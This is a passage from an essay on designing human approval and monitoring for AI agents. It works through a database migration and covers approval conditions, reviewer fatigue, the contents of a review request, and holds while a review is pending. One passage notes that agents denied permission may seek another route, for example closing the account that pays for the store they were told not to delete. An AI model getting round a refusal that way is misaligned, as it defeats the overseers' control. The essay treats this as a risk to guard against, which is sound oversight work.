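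Real checks are sometimes wrong, so Boutilier's agent keeps a probability for each precondition and updates it after every report. Whether to check now also depends on whether the agent will check again later. Solving the full problem exactly for three steps took 2.7 hours of computing. Solving each precondition's problem separately and combining the answers took about six seconds, and the resulting decisions were on average within 5% of the best possible value and at worst about 17% below it. When every precondition was at least 90% likely to hold, all the approximate decisions were optimal.

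The model assumes that preconditions fail independently, but a single software update could make several fail at once. Boutilier suggests saving effort by monitoring only a plan's *critical points*, after which the plan becomes very hard to abandon. In the migration, the deletion is an obvious critical point. Some products already ask for approval twice. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the programming agent Devin stops for approval after planning and again after writing the code.

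### Who decides that a change is relevant

The executor shouldn't judge relevance alone, since its task is to finish the plan, but the approver can't look at every change either.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to sort an agent's actions that could also be used for changes in the situation. Rules block some actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person reviews the rest. For the migration, a mismatch between the stores would automatically block the deletion, a laptop update would pass, and a change that fits neither rule would go to a reviewer. The rules need maintenance, which becomes a burden if they are too detailed, but rules that are too coarse stop harmless work.

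The executor should probably be allowed to ask for a review whenever it has a doubt, but not to decide that a failed condition doesn't matter. The person who does decide should have no stake in the answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that people who benefit from an AI system's output not oversee it, since they have a reason not to intervene. If the migration's manager has promised to finish by Friday, someone else should judge the late batch.

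### Reviewers who stop reading

Too many reviews can make reviewing worthless. Suppose 20 facts about the company's computers change every day, but a relevant change happens only once every 50 days. If every change triggered a review, there would be 1,000 reviews for each relevant change. At $400 each, the company would spend $400,000 to prevent a $200,000 loss, and the reviewer would probably have stopped checking carefully long before the relevant change came up.

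*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews, and those whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The AI-written code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the researchers had no direct measure of its quality.

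In interviews and surveys for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a reviewer whose performance improves during a short warm-up and then declines as work accumulates. If that model is right, an unnecessary review makes the next one worse, in addition to costing $400.

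Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by one person, and both may help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes watching whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, since a reviewer who no longer asks questions has probably stopped reviewing. Sending fewer requests seems more promising than any of these, because it deals with the cause.

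### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer who receives only the same four steps again will probably give the same answer.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, typically because it showed a command but not its effects on the files. A plan step such as "Delete the old store" also names an action without showing its effects.

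The reviewer should therefore see the changed facts first, then the approved properties they threaten. For the late batch, the request might contain the following.

| Item | Content |
| --- | --- |
| What has changed | 200 records arrived in the old store at noon on Wednesday, and the new store does not have them |
| Which property this affects | No record is lost |
| What happens if the plan continues | Step 4 destroys all 200 |
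| What has already happened | Steps 1 and 2 are complete, and nothing has been deleted |
| Options | Copy and check the 200 records for about $8, stop the migration, or accept the loss |

The $8 is based on the same price per record as the original copy and check, and would bring the total to about $458. The plan can go at the end for anyone who wants to reread it.

### While the review is pending

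Waiting does little harm in the migration, but delaying an approved fix for a security hole leaves the hole open. The approver should decide in advance, for each step, whether the executor should continue, pause or go back to a safe state during a review. A reasonable default is to continue with steps that can be undone and hold the rest. A US agency must do much the same when it reopens a consultation about a protected species.

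The hold has to cover effects as well as commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route when someone refuses them permission. An executor that isn't allowed to delete the old store might instead close the account that pays for it.

The situation also keeps changing during the review. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time from submitting code to its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because of longer queues. At 0.02 relevant changes a day, there is a 1.1% chance of another relevant change within 13.5 hours, more than five times the 0.2% threshold. By that standard, the reviewer's new answer is already out of date when the executor receives it. A model acting as reviewer can also slow down. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes replanning requests that take longer as the history they include grows, and limits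 the text and time allowed for each request.

*Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (Thomas, Shimony and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which an agent must wait for permission or some other event before it can start. The agent can make a plan when the signal comes and start again if the plan has expired by the time it is ready, but agents that did this often failed on difficult problems. The paper's method instead prepares the best plan for every possible start time. In its example, a delivery robot is waiting for a chef to finish a meal, and a freight train will block the faster of two roads from 3:20 to 3:40. The robot takes the fast road if it leaves before 3:20 and the slow road if it leaves between 3:20 and 3:30. After that, it does better to wait for the train to pass. This collection of plans grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, unlike the universal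 plans described earlier.

An approver could approve such a collection at once, and a delay would then do no harm. But this works only when every change is known in advance, as with a train timetable. If a batch of records can arrive unannounced, the executor still needs to recheck just before the step.

### Approval conditions for the migration

On Monday, the approver could attach these conditions to the permission:

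1. The permission covers the four steps, in order, on the two named stores.
2. Before step 1, the expected total cost is still under $500.
3. Before step 3, the new store holds every record in the old one.
4. Before step 4, the executor makes the old store read-only and confirms condition 3 again.
5. Before step 4, three more things are true. The delete command is the version the company tested, no other team has used the old store since the last review, and the records manager has confirmed that day that no rule requires the company to keep it.
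6. If a condition fails, or the executor has any other doubt, it stops, keeps both stores running and asks for a review. It may not waive a condition.
7. The head of data, who has no stake in the deadline, decides whether an unlisted change matters.
8. If nobody answers, the executor deletes nothing. The permission ends at 5 p.m. on Friday in any case.

On Wednesday, condition 3 fails. The executor stops, leaving the application running on the old store, and tells the head of data about the 200 late records. The head of data approves copying them and asks the other team to send its next batch to the new store. On Thursday the executor copies and checks the late records, switches the application to the new store, locks the old one, tests the remaining conditions and deletes the old store.

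Condition 5 still has a gap. If the finance team reads the old store only on the last day of each month, a log that starts on Monday won't show their use. Before giving permission, the approver should ask for a list of everyone who has used the store in the past year.
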